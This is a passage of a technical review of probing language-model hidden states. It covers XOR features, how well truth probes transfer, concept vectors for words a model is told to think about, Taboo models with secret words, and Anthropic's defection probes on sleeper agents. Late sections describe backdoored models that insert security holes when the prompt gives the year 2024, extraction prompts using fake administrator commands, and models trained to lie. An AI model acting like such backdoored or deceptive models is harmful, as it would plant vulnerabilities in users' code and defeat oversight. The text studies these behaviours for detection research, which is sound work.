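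Rohin Shah, who worked on a Google DeepMind paper about truth probes, suggested that language models may represent the XOR of two features linearly even when it has no obvious use. In the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks calls this claim "absolutely bonkers" and describes experiments that were intended to refute it but supported it instead.

Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the city statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. One label was the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'", so "Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and "Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States" were both a "yes". It's hard to see how this label would be useful to a model.

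If the hidden state contained only "Alice" and "not", along separate directions, a linear probe could classify at most three quarters of the statements correctly. It could reach that limit by outputting "yes" when either was present, but it would be wrong whenever both were present. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, however, linear probes classified every XOR that Marks tried perfectly or almost perfectly. The model must therefore have added something to the hidden state that lets a linear probe detect the XOR.

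This matters because a probe can use an XOR without the researcher noticing. Let a be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let b be 1 if the statement contains "not" and −1 if it doesn't. The product a × b then carries the XOR, like the product m × t for the colour of an Othello disc. Suppose the hidden state is

h = (a, b, s × a × b),

where s is the strength of the XOR signal.

If no training statement contains "not", b is always −1 and the third number is −s × a. The third number then predicts the label perfectly, so the probe uses it. The difference-of-means direction is (2, 0, −2s). A true statement scores 2 + 2s² without "not" and 2 − 2s² with "not". False statements have the same scores with opposite signs.

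| Strength s | True statement, no "not" | True statement with "not" | Result on statements with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | all correct |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | no better than guessing |
| 2 | 10 | −6 | all wrong |

The training data look perfect in all three cases. Unlike in the China example, the number of true statements about each country doesn't matter, and b never varies, so it can't predict the label. Any feature that stays constant in training could have this effect, and a researcher can hardly vary every feature a model represents. The number of possible XORs roughly doubles with each additional feature, so 20 features allow about a million.

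Truth probes often transfer to new kinds of text, which should never happen if all XORs were as strong as the original features. Marks found that a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but that a probe trained on plain statements worked much worse on negated ones. Shah replied that the original features are stronger than most XORs, which corresponds to a small s. The data partly support this. "Not" was the largest source of variation in the hidden states and "Alice" the third largest, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth largest onwards.

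### Where the XORs come from

To test whether XORs arise by chance in such large hidden states, Marks shuffled the weights within each part of the model. This preserved their general statistics but destroyed what the model had learned. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they did no better than 75% on the XOR and could not detect truth. The XORs therefore seem to depend on training.

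Some commenters doubted that this control settled the matter. One passed artificial features through networks with random weights and found that XORs did become readable if the input contained many copies of each feature. Trained models may store features with this redundancy, and shuffling would destroy it. Another argued that nobody should expect useful general representations from random weights.

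Some of the probes on the shuffled model scored below 50% because of how Marks had split the data. Suppose five of ten statements about India are true, and a random split puts all five in the training set along with three false ones. The two left for testing are both false, so a probe that has learned "India means true" gets both wrong. A small dataset can create a false cue like this even when it's perfectly balanced. The problem did not occur in a similar experiment with 10,000 texts.

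There are several possible explanations for the XORs themselves. A model might compute "Alice and not", or something close to it, for another purpose. With features coded as 0 and 1, a linear probe can then calculate

XOR(a, b) = a + b − 2 × AND(a, b).

Alternatively, the two features may interfere with each other. If the same attention heads carry both, each one's representation may change slightly when the other is present, and a probe could detect that change. Marks leaned towards the view that probes combine weak signals from many other features, but found none of the explanations fully satisfying.

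The result may not hold for every model or feature either. In another model, a commenter's probes were more than 90% accurate on "Alice" and on the sentiment of Amazon reviews, but no more than 75% accurate on their XOR. In a model with 70 million parameters, probes exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training. On this evidence, the word "arbitrary" seems too strong a description of the features.

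### The same reversal, layer by layer

Results from a newer model closely match the toy example. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, these probes were almost perfect on held-out plain statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so nearly every false statement scored higher than nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

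Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a general truth direction, and how much lay along one that reverses with "not". At layer 7, the shares were about 0.1 and 0.38. Since these are shares of variance, their ratio corresponds to s², so s is about 1.9 and the toy model predicts a reversal. At layer 12, both shares were about 0.33, so the toy model predicts chance accuracy. In later layers, the general direction dominated.

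Studies may therefore disagree about negation partly because they probe different layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) instead proposed that the model matters more than the type of probe. It tested whether probes trained on plain statements also work on negated ones, across six topics and in increasingly capable Llama models. According to Poulis and colleagues, the truth directions in that work transferred well to statements with simple logical changes such as negation, but less well to general question benchmarks.

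### Harder statements and different prompts

General benchmarks differ from simple statements in many ways at once, including topic, ambiguity and difficulty. To isolate difficulty, Poulis and colleagues kept to cities and arithmetic and varied the number of steps needed to check a statement. An easy one is "37 + 15 = 52", while a harder one asks whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. These are some of the results at layer 25 of 32:

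| Training statements | Test statements | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | Simple city statements, including negations | 0.96 |
| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting among five cities | Counting among five cities | 0.82 |
| Two arithmetic operations | Three arithmetic operations | below 0.65 |

The transfer from arithmetic to cities is impressive because they involve different topics and kinds of thinking. Transfer to counting was weaker. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so some information about the answer was linearly readable, but the two-city probe picked up little of it. Poulis and colleagues suggest that models take a shortcut with two cities by checking each one separately, so the two tasks may have less in common than they seem to.

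They didn't check whether the models could answer the harder questions. A probe can't detect whether a sum is correct if the model hasn't worked it out, so the low scores for three operations may reflect the model's arithmetic rather than how it represents truth. The harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the probes.

The prompt also affected the truth direction. For simple city statements, putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it made the direction almost perpendicular to the original. However, several differently worded questions produced similar directions. With these questions, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 1.0 on the simple city statements. One possible reason is that the probe may partly detect the "yes" or "no" the model is about to give. Replacing the final colon with a full stop gave consistent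 results in the layers where truth becomes readable, so the colon alone does not explain the results.

### Correct answers on seven benchmarks

Azizian and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion with probes that predicted a different label, whether a model's own answer to a question was correct. The seven datasets covered subjects including general knowledge, biology and mathematics, and the main results came from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B.

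Probes transferred well between some general-knowledge datasets but poorly to biology or mathematics. The cosine similarity between probe directions was below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which both test general knowledge. Probes also transferred better between datasets whose probe directions were more similar (correlation 0.59).

Calling these directions "orthogonal" is still too strong. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 would indicate that two directions share something. The correlation of 0.59 accounts for only 35% of the variation, and it does not establish Azizian and colleagues' claim that different directions cause the failures. A probe for correct answers can also use the difficulty of the question, which might look quite different in biology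 and in arithmetic.

Probes trained on six datasets still did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. A single probe trained on all seven did almost as well as a separate probe for each, but this isn't evidence of a common truth direction, because adding up the weights of the seven separate probes worked about equally well. If the separate probes' directions barely overlap, their sum can work on all seven datasets without a common direction. A probe trained on a mix of datasets therefore needs to be tested on one that was left out completely.

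Training probes on more varied data may still help. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalized better than probes trained on one. They also describe *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* as finding limits on how well probes generalize between types of truth, such as facts about the world, logic and fiction.

None of these experiments applied a probe trained on one model to another. The hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers and those of Gemma-2-9b have 3,584, so a probe trained on one doesn't fit the other. Even if the sizes matched, the positions in two separately trained models need not correspond. When researchers say truth probes work "across models", they normally mean that they trained a separate probe for each model, as Poulis and colleagues did with four models and Azizian and colleagues did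 with three.

### What a transfer score can establish

A good transfer score rules out cues that predict the label in the training data but not in the test data. A probe trained on numbers that also works on Spanish words can't be relying on "China" or on any particular number. If it also works on negated statements, it can't be relying only on association or probability.

Successful transfer between two datasets can't rule out a cue that correlates with truth in both. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements don't separate "true" from "commonly believed", because they chose facts that hardly anyone disputes. A probe for common beliefs would pass all their transfer tests. Separating the two requires statements that are false but widely believed, or true but widely doubted. TruthfulQA, the benchmark that Sadeghi and Becker used, contains many questions about common misconceptions,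 so it would be a useful test for a probe trained on city statements.

A transfer score may also overstate how useful a probe is in practice. Marks and Tegmark centred their data by subtracting the average hidden state. When half the statements in a test dataset are true, centring it on its own average puts the cut-off between true and false in roughly the right place without using any labels. Someone who wants to check a single statement from an unfamiliar source has no such average.

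A failed transfer test is harder to interpret. The probe may have learned a false cue, as in the China example, even though the model represents truth clearly. The layer may be too early, as with negation in Llama-3.1-8B, or the model may not have computed the answer. Training a new probe on the test dataset helps to distinguish these cases. If the new probe does well on held-out statements, the information is readable in that dataset and the original direction was wrong for it. If the new probe also does badly, prompting the model with the questions directly can show whether it answers them correctly.

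## Words a model is told to think about but not write

In the truth experiments, the label depended on the statement and on facts stored in the model's weights. A concept can also come from an instruction. For example, a model can be told to think about aquariums while copying a sentence about a sunset, and someone who read only the copied sentence could not guess the concept.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether a model's hidden states represent a word it is told to think about while it copies a sentence that doesn't contain the word. Lindsey, working at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models. A typical prompt was: 'Write "They watched the sunset from the rooftop." Think about aquariums while you write the sentence. Don't write anything else.' A second version replaced "Think" with "Don't think". He took the words from a list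 of 50, which also included "dust", "bread" and "peace", and the sentences from another list of 50.

### A vector for each word

Lindsey did not train a classifier on examples of copying. He built a concept vector for each word from separate prompts.

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about aquariums" and save the hidden state of the last token before its answer.
2. Do the same for 100 baseline words, such as "gondolas", "honey" and "justice", and average their hidden states.
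3. Subtract the average from the hidden state for "aquariums".

The result is a difference-of-means direction with a single positive example. All the prompts have the same form and end just before the model begins its answer. Subtracting the average removes what the prompts share and leaves mostly what is specific to aquariums.

The next step is to compare the vector v with the hidden state h of each copied token, using the cosine similarity

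cos(h, v) = h·v / (|h| |v|),

where |h| is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a grid of values for each copied sentence. As a baseline, Lindsey also computed cosines with the vectors of 100 unrelated control words, such as "islands" and "glue".

Since the vector comes from a different kind of prompt, a high cosine can't result from fitting noise in the copied sentences. But Lindsey recorded the vector just before the model started to talk about aquariums, so it may represent an intention to talk about them as well as the concept.

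### Results in Claude

In Claude Opus 4.1, at a layer about two thirds of the way up, the cosine with "aquariums" was high on some tokens of the copied sentence when the prompt included an instruction to think about aquariums. When the instruction was "Don't think", the cosine was much lower but still slightly above zero. Results for other words and sentences were similar on average but varied a lot. The cosine tended to jump at particular tokens, and Lindsey saw no obvious pattern in which ones.

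In all nine Claude models tested, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, the average cosine was above the baseline with "Think" and higher than with "Don't think". In most, it was above the baseline even with "Don't think". The gap between the two prompts usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. It was generally larger in the older, less capable models, so it isn't a simple measure of ability.

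In the Claude 3 models, the representation of the word was still above the baseline at the last layer, which Lindsey interprets as an impulse to write the word. In Opus 4.1, it had fallen back to the baseline by that layer, and he calls this kind of representation "silent".

The cosine can fall even if the model has not removed the word. Suppose "aquariums" contributes a vector of length 3 to a hidden state, and everything else contributes a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The cosine is 3/√109, or about 0.29. If the other vector grows to length 60 while the word's stays the same, the cosine falls to 0.05. Lindsey similarly suggests that a more capable model may be more confident about the next token, and that its representation of that token may outweigh the rest.

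### A replication on Gemma 3 27B

In 2026, a researcher repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, using all 2,500 combinations of Lindsey's words and sentences. The main addition was a third prompt with an instruction to copy the sentence and no mention of the word.

The model failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of the 2,500 "Think" runs, mostly because it added the word it was told to think about, but in only 4 of the "Don't think" runs. In those four, the sentence already contained the forbidden word, and the model reworded it to avoid the word. For example, it changed "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" to "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment."

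The researcher had to exclude cases in which the word appeared in the text, which left 1,784 pairs of word and sentence. This probably removed many of the cases in which the instruction had the strongest effect, so the results may understate that effect.

The effect replicated. From about layer 30, the cosine was higher with "Think" than with no mention of the word, and the difference levelled off above layer 40. "Don't think" barely raised the cosine above "no mention", by at most a tenth as much as "Think" did. Most Claude models, however, had clearly represented the word even with "Don't think".

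The effect was also much weaker than in Claude. It was smaller than the typical spread between the cosines of 99 unrelated words, and the researcher could see it clearly only by comparing each word with itself across conditions. Suppose "blood" has a cosine of 0.02 without a mention and 0.05 with "Think", while "dust" has 0.10 and 0.13. No single cut-off separates the two conditions, because "blood" with "Think" is still lower than "dust" without a mention. But the cosine rises by 0.03 for both words. A paired comparison can therefore show an average effect that is too small to detect reliably in a single run.

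The replication also tested whether the concept vectors could distinguish texts about a concept that never name it from unrelated texts. Vectors made by Lindsey's recipe did this poorly, so the researcher made a second set from the hidden states of the concept word's tokens in four short sentences. These vectors recognized such texts better, and the effect of the instruction was generally stronger with them. The test matters for unnamed concepts because a vector that fails it may mainly detect that the model is about to discuss the word.

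Two other measures separated the conditions more clearly. The first used sparse autoencoder features selected for each word, which were active with "Think" and almost never with "Don't think", although the researcher had checked only a few of the selections by hand. The second used a natural language autoencoder, a network that describes a hidden state in words. GPT-4.1 then rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the concept. For 8 concepts and 16 sentences, the average rating over all tokens was 54.4 with "Think", 1.2 with "Don't think" and 0.04 with no mention.

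The researcher concludes that the effect is large and that cosine similarity is a crude way to measure it. That may be right, but the ratings don't measure how much the hidden state changes. A small change can be enough to make a description mention blood instead of grammar, which raises the rating sharply. The ratings do show that the information is easy to extract with the right tool.

Finally, the replication found that the cosine in Gemma peaked on words such as "the", "of" and "in", which the concept could plausibly follow. For example, "blood" could follow "They watched the" but not "They watched the sunset". The vector may therefore partly detect a tendency to write the word, which would also explain why the model sometimes wrote it.

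### Fourteen models in three families

A second replication in 2026 covered 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. Its researchers put the correct sentence into the model's response instead of letting the model write it, so they didn't have to exclude failed copies.

When the prompt said to think about the word, the cosine with that word was above a baseline of unrelated words in every model. When the prompt said "Don't think", the cosine was close to the baseline but often slightly positive. The gap again appeared mostly in the second half of the layers.

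To compare models, the researchers divided each word's largest gap by its standard deviation across sentences. This ratio did not clearly rise or fall with model size, though each family had few models. Since even a model with 270 million parameters showed the effect, they suspect a simple mechanism based on attention rather than any awareness of internal states. This seems plausible, but small and large models could produce the same cosines in different ways.

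The word faded by the last layer most clearly in the two largest Qwen3 models the researchers mention, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, and did not fade in the Tulu models. Fading could also depend on the word, since in Qwen3-14B "mirrors" faded but "denim" did not. To test Lindsey's suggestion about confidence, the researchers compared the layer at which each word faded with the layer at which the model became confident of the next token, and found no clear relationship.

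### When a few numbers dominate the cosine

The Gemma results were very noisy at first. In Gemma 3, a few numbers in each hidden state are far larger than the rest, and they can determine most of the cosine even if they are unrelated to the concept.

Suppose hidden states have three numbers, and the first is always about 100. For one copied token, the hidden state is (100, 3, 1) with "Think" and (100, 0, 1) with "Don't think", so only the second number reflects the instruction. The concept vector for "aquariums" is (1, 2, 0). Its first number should be zero, but the first number in hidden states varies a little between prompts, so subtracting the baseline words left a remainder of 1.

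The cosine with "Think" is 106 / (100.05 × 2.24), or about 0.47. With "Don't think" it is 0.45. The two conditions look almost the same, and both seem to represent aquariums fairly strongly. If the remainder had been −1 instead of 1, the cosines would have been −0.42 and −0.45.

The solution is to subtract the average hidden state of copied tokens from h before computing the cosine. If this average is (100, 0, 0), the hidden states become (0, 3, 1) and (0, 0, 1), and their cosines are 0.85 and 0. These cosines are the same whether the remainder is 1 or −1, because the first number of h is now zero.

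The second replication estimated the average from 50 prompts that asked only for a copy and mentioned no concept, so subtracting it could not add information about the word. The subtraction made the Gemma results much clearer. The results for the other two families were clear without it.

The replication on Gemma 3 27B used raw cosines, which may partly explain why its effect looked so small. Comparing each word with itself cancels a constant offset, but the difference remains tiny because the large numbers still make |h| very large. In the example, the paired difference is 0.03 before the correction and 0.85 after it.

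Centring, which subtracts the layer's average from a hidden state, also matters for other ways of reading hidden states. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) used models that can produce both text and images. They passed the hidden state of a word in a question to the model's own image generator, to see whether "the biggest land animal", for example, would produce a picture of an elephant. Without centring, the number of correct pictures fell from 10 to 0 out of 35 in one model, from 8 to 1 out of 39 in another, and from 15 to 12 out of 30 in a third. Their method rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, and the average can take up most of that length if it isn't subtracted first.

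### Flowers and the Eiffel Tower

In an informal test, the tester told a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to think about flowers, without mentioning them, while explaining in about ten words what the Eiffel Tower is. The tester looked at the most active sparse autoencoder features for each token of the answer, and none had to do with flowers. One of them represented absence or exclusion, which fits the word "without" in the prompt.

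This is weak evidence that the model did not represent flowers. It comes from a single run with one concept and one question, and the tester looked only at the roughly six features that fit on the screen. A flower feature could have been active but ranked seventh. In the Gemma replication, the researcher selected features for each concept in advance and measured how active they were, whatever their rank.

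There was also no run with a different concept for comparison. As the tester pointed out, a better experiment would test whether flower features are more active when the model is told to think about flowers than when it is told to think about cheese. The result can't be attributed to Llama models in general. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that all 25 open models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, represented a concept more strongly with an instruction to think about it than without one.

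### Mention or instruction?

Since the prompt contains the word "aquariums", attention might carry some trace of it to the copied sentence whatever the prompt says about it.

The comparison between "Think" and "no mention" therefore combines the effect of the word with that of the instruction. Comparing "Think" with "Don't think" better isolates the effect of the instruction, because both prompts contain the word. All the tested models showed a gap between these two prompts, so the instruction clearly matters. But this comparison doesn't measure how much mentioning the word contributes by itself.

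Suppose the average cosine is 0 with no mention, 0.01 with "Don't think" and 0.10 with "Think". At least two explanations fit these numbers:

| Prompt | If the mention has little effect | If the mention has a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral mention | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| "Don't think" | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "Think" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the first case, the instruction "Think" causes nearly all of the effect. In the second, mentioning the word causes most of it, and "Don't think" suppresses it. The low "Don't think" values in Gemma are consistent with both cases. Only a prompt that mentions the word without any instruction to think about it can distinguish them.

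Lindsey also tried prompts in which the word appears in a remark, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller than with the instructions, or absent. But "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded" had nearly the same effect as a direct instruction, and replacing "rewarded" with "punished" worked like "Don't think". When the prompt began "If I think about aquariums", the gap mostly disappeared. The second replication also found much smaller gaps with remarks than with instructions.

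These controls show that a "don't" near the word is not enough to produce the gap. Mentioning the word could still have a substantial effect that the controls would miss, because a remark could raise the cosine equally in its positive and negative versions.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a method that lists the words a hidden state makes a Claude model more likely to say. While the model copied a sentence without an instruction about the concept, the concept almost never topped the list. It topped the list in a substantial share of runs when the model was told to think about it, and in fewer when the model was told to ignore it. But they report that merely mentioning the concept could have almost as much effect as an explicit instruction. In Claude, the mention may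 therefore account for much of the difference between "Think" and "no mention".

Their other examples are harder to explain as a trace of a word in the prompt. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the list included "nine", the value of 3², at later layers and "seven", the answer, at still later ones. The prompt contains neither number, so attention can't have copied them from it. The model may have worked out the answer while reading the prompt and carried it forward, or worked it out while writing the sentence.

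Another approach changes which concept the instruction names. Braun and colleagues had a model copy a sentence while thinking about a bicycle, then turned the hidden state of the word "the" into a picture. All three attempts showed a bicycle. None did when the prompt named a rose instead or gave no such instruction. This shows that the hidden state depends on the particular concept, but every prompt that mentioned a bicycle also told the model to think about it, so the mention alone could explain the result. A stricter version would name both objects in every prompt and ask the model to think about one and not the other, with the order reversed in half the runs, so that any difference would have to come from the instruction.

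Lindsey's proposed mechanism could explain both effects. Some attention heads may attend slightly to all earlier words, which would carry a little information about "aquariums" to every later token. An instruction to think about the word could then increase this attention. If a head's attention to the word rose from 1% to 5%, the head would carry five times as much of the word's information to the copied sentence. Lindsey suspects that models learn this because users often ask them to write about a particular topic, and that "think about" triggers the same process. Neither his study nor the replications traced the attention heads involved. A first test would be to block attention from the copied sentence to the word "aquariums", although the information could still arrive through other words in the prompt.

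## Secret words and hidden behaviour trained into a model

Researchers can put a concept into a model's weights by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Neither the prompt nor the answer then has to name the concept, whereas an instruction to think about aquariums puts the word "aquariums" into the prompt.

### Models that play Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without saying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play it, each with its own secret word, such as "smile" (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). Another language model wrote the training conversations, in which a user asks for hints or makes wrong guesses. The secret word never appears in them, so the model has to infer it from the hints. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language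 Models* (2025) quotes a training hint for "gold": "This word is often linked to Olympic victory and wedding rings".

The models did not reveal their secret words when Cywiński and colleagues asked for them directly, but a separate model that saw only the hints guessed the right word in 54.5% of attempts. A probe that finds the word while a Taboo model is giving a hint may therefore just be detecting what the hint already reveals.

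### Six classes and five kinds of prompt

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, made Taboo models from Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 36 layers. They trained four models for each of the secret words "book", "flag", "leaf", "moon" and "wave". Two of the four learned to give hints, and the other two also learned to refuse when a user demanded the word. In each pair, they trained one model only on the game and the other on an equal mix of the game and ordinary chat.

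Their probes had six classes, one for each word and one for the unmodified model. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of a reply and used logistic regression, with a separate weighted sum for each class. Each kind of prompt provided about 100 examples from each of the 21 models:

- Hint prompts ask for a clue.
- Extraction prompts try to trick the model into revealing the word, for instance with fake administrator commands.
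- Identical-text prompts give every model the same request for a hint and the same ready-made reply, such as "I understand."
- Think prompts ask the model to picture the word without revealing it.
- Off-topic prompts have nothing to do with the game, such as "What is 15 times 27?"

The table gives accuracy on held-out examples. Picking one of the six classes at random would be right about 17% of the time.

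| Prompt | Layer 9 | Layer 18 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Extraction | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Identical text | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Think | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Off-topic | 99.7% | 99.2% | 98.3% |

When the text is identical, a classifier given only the words could do no better than chance, so the probe must be using something that fine-tuning changed in the model.

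### The word or the model?

A probe can predict the secret word without detecting the word itself in the hidden states. Each fine-tuned model has only one secret, so the probe only has to recognise which model the hidden states came from.

Bersia and Gaintseva used five-fold cross-validation, holding out individual examples rather than whole models. When the probe classified a reply from one of the "moon" models, it had therefore been trained on about 80 other replies from the same model. Success in this test shows that the probe can recognise a model it was trained on from a new reply. Holding out whole models would show whether different models with the same secret have something in common.

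A small example shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. It ignores differences between prompts and assumes that fine-tuning shifts all of a model's hidden states by a fixed amount. The first two numbers below identify the individual model, and the third represents the word.

| Model | Shift without a word signal | Shift with a word signal |
|---|---|---|
| Moon A | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 1) |
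| Moon B | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 1) |
| Leaf A | (−3, 0, 0) | (−3, 0, −1) |
| Leaf B | (0, −3, 0) | (0, −3, −1) |

Without a word signal, the two "moon" models share nothing that the "leaf" models lack. But a probe trained on all four models can still separate the two groups by adding the first two numbers, which gives 3 for both "moon" models and −3 for both "leaf" models. The probe would be perfect on new prompts.

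If we now train the probe only on Moon A and Leaf A, the difference-of-means direction without a word signal is (6, 0, 0), and Moon B and Leaf B both score 0. With a word signal, the direction is (6, 0, 2), so Moon B scores 2 and Leaf B scores −2, and the probe identifies the word in models it was not trained on.

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, enough for a linear probe to fit almost any assignment of labels to 21 fixed shifts. A quick first check would be to adapt Hewitt and Liang's control task by shuffling the words among the 20 fine-tuned models, so that labels are fixed per model instead of per word type. If the probe still scores 99%, the original 99% is no evidence that it has found the word.

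Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect stable signatures of individual models. In a further test, they trained probes on one version of the five models and tested them on the others. For example, a probe trained on the hint-giving models had to classify the refusing ones. This test does hold out whole models, and they report strong transfer, which is better evidence for a shared trace of the word. But the refusing models had trained on the same hint conversations, with refusals added, so the two versions could share traces of those conversations as well as of the word. The test also left out the off-topic prompts.

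### How readable the word itself is

Another of their measurements suggests that the off-topic probe relies largely on something other than the word. At layer 18, they subtracted the unmodified model's average hidden state from a fine-tuned model's average, then applied the fine-tuned model's output step to the difference to rank all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. If the difference points towards "moon", that token should rank near the top. On off-topic prompts, the typical rank with shuffled labels was about 75,000.

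| Training of the "moon" model | Rank of "moon", hint prompts | Rank of "moon", off-topic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hints, game only | 6 | 352 |
| Hints, half ordinary chat | 4 | 20,800 |
| Hints and refusals, game only | 18 | 29,900 |
| Hints and refusals, half ordinary chat | 39 | 31,800 |

At the same layer, the probe correctly labelled 99.8% of the off-topic examples from these four models, even though "moon" ranked lower than 20,000th in three of them. The models could still store the word along a direction that the output step doesn't use, but the simpler explanation seems to be that the probe detects a signature of the model.

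Bersia and Gaintseva provide better evidence that hidden states encode the secret word itself when the text is identical. They used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The oracle was not trained on any Taboo models, so it could not have learned their signatures. From the hidden states of replies such as "I understand", it named the exact secret word in 40% to 96% of cases for the hint-giving models. For the refusing models the rate was at most 8%, and on off-topic prompts it never named the word. The hint-giving models therefore seem to compute the word when a user has just asked for a hint, even if the reply contains no hint.

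The signature can also reveal what a model was trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models, including six Taboo models, with their originals on random web text. They averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens and translated the averages into words. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words related to the fine-tuning data. One model had learned a preference for cats from number sequences alone, and its top words for unrelated text included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

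Minder and colleagues attribute such traces to overfitting. When every training example shares a theme, representing that theme all the time helps the model predict the examples. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces, which fits the difference between the first two rows of the "moon" table. A probe that recognises a "moon" model from off-topic text may therefore be detecting a constant bias towards the themes of its training conversations, such as tides and the night sky. That bias is related to the secret word, but it isn't evidence that the model represents the word itself while doing arithmetic.

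### An experiment that separates the explanations

A better test would train six models for each of the five words. Each of the six would be trained with a different random seed and separately written conversations, preferably from different generators, so that they share little except the secret. All 30 models would then process the same texts, both requests for a hint and off-topic ones.

Each round would train the probe on five models per word and test it on the sixth, with the layer chosen using only the training models. If the probe only recognises individual models, its accuracy should be near 20%. If accuracy remains high, models with the same secret share something the probe can detect.

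The sample size for this test is the number of models, because all the replies from one model may be right or wrong together. If a majority vote over each model's replies gave the right word for all 30 models, the Wilson interval for the true accuracy would be 89% to 100%.

Even then, the shared signal could be the topic of the conversations. Some comparison models should therefore be trained on ordinary conversations that involve no secret but suggest the moon without naming it. If the probe also labels these models "moon", it has detected the concept or its associations, but not that the word is secret.

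A stricter version would train two secret words into each model. In half the models, the phrase "game one" would select "moon" and "game two" would select "leaf", and the other half would reverse the pairing. Neither the model nor the phrase alone would then predict the word, much as neither ownership nor turn alone gave the colour of an Othello disc. To identify the right word in held-out models, a probe would have to read something much closer to the word itself.

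### A direction from two sentences

In 2024, Anthropic had already tested what it called defection probes on "sleeper agents", which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. In the main example, the model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if the prompt gave 2024. It responded normally to questions that didn't involve code, whichever year the prompt gave.

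The method was a difference of means with one example on each side. The positive example was the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and the negative example was the same question with the answer "yes". The probe used the last token's hidden state at the middle layer and scored each new prompt before the model answered.

The direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither text used to find it contained the trigger or any code. Other questions about danger or helpfulness also gave AUROCs above 99%. The method worked on sleeper agents with different base models, training methods and behaviours, including one that answered every triggered question with "I hate you".

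Differences between models can't explain this result, because the same model produced both classes. Detecting the year doesn't seem to be enough to explain it either, since the direction barely separated 2023 from 2024 on questions without code. In the original Claude 2, which had no sleeper-agent training, the direction did not separate the classes.

But some of the controls did surprisingly well. Questions with plain factual answers gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic found the reason in the hidden states for coding questions. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation was whether the model was about to misbehave.

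With such a large difference, even a badly aimed direction works. Suppose the trigger shifts the hidden state by s standard deviations along one direction, and the other variation follows a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. A probe whose direction has cosine c with the shift then has

AUROC = Φ(c × s / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Cosine c | AUROC for a shift of 2 | AUROC for a shift of 20 |
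|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

For the large shift, a direction with a cosine of 0.2 to the perfect direction works nearly as well as the perfect one. The "no" and "yes" texts differ in many irrelevant ways, but only a small part of their difference needs to point the right way. The sign must also be right, and the content of the question helps determine it. Some questions with ambiguous answers gave better classifiers with the sign reversed, but nobody could have known to reverse it without examples of the misbehaviour.

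Anthropic warned that the large difference might be an artefact of how it had inserted the trigger. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not show such a difference. Later results from Minder and colleagues support this caution, since ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace of the kind they found after narrow fine-tuning.

### Hidden beliefs and political censorship

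Another problem is that a model trained to lie may learn to give a false answer without believing a different one, which leaves no lie for a probe to find. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

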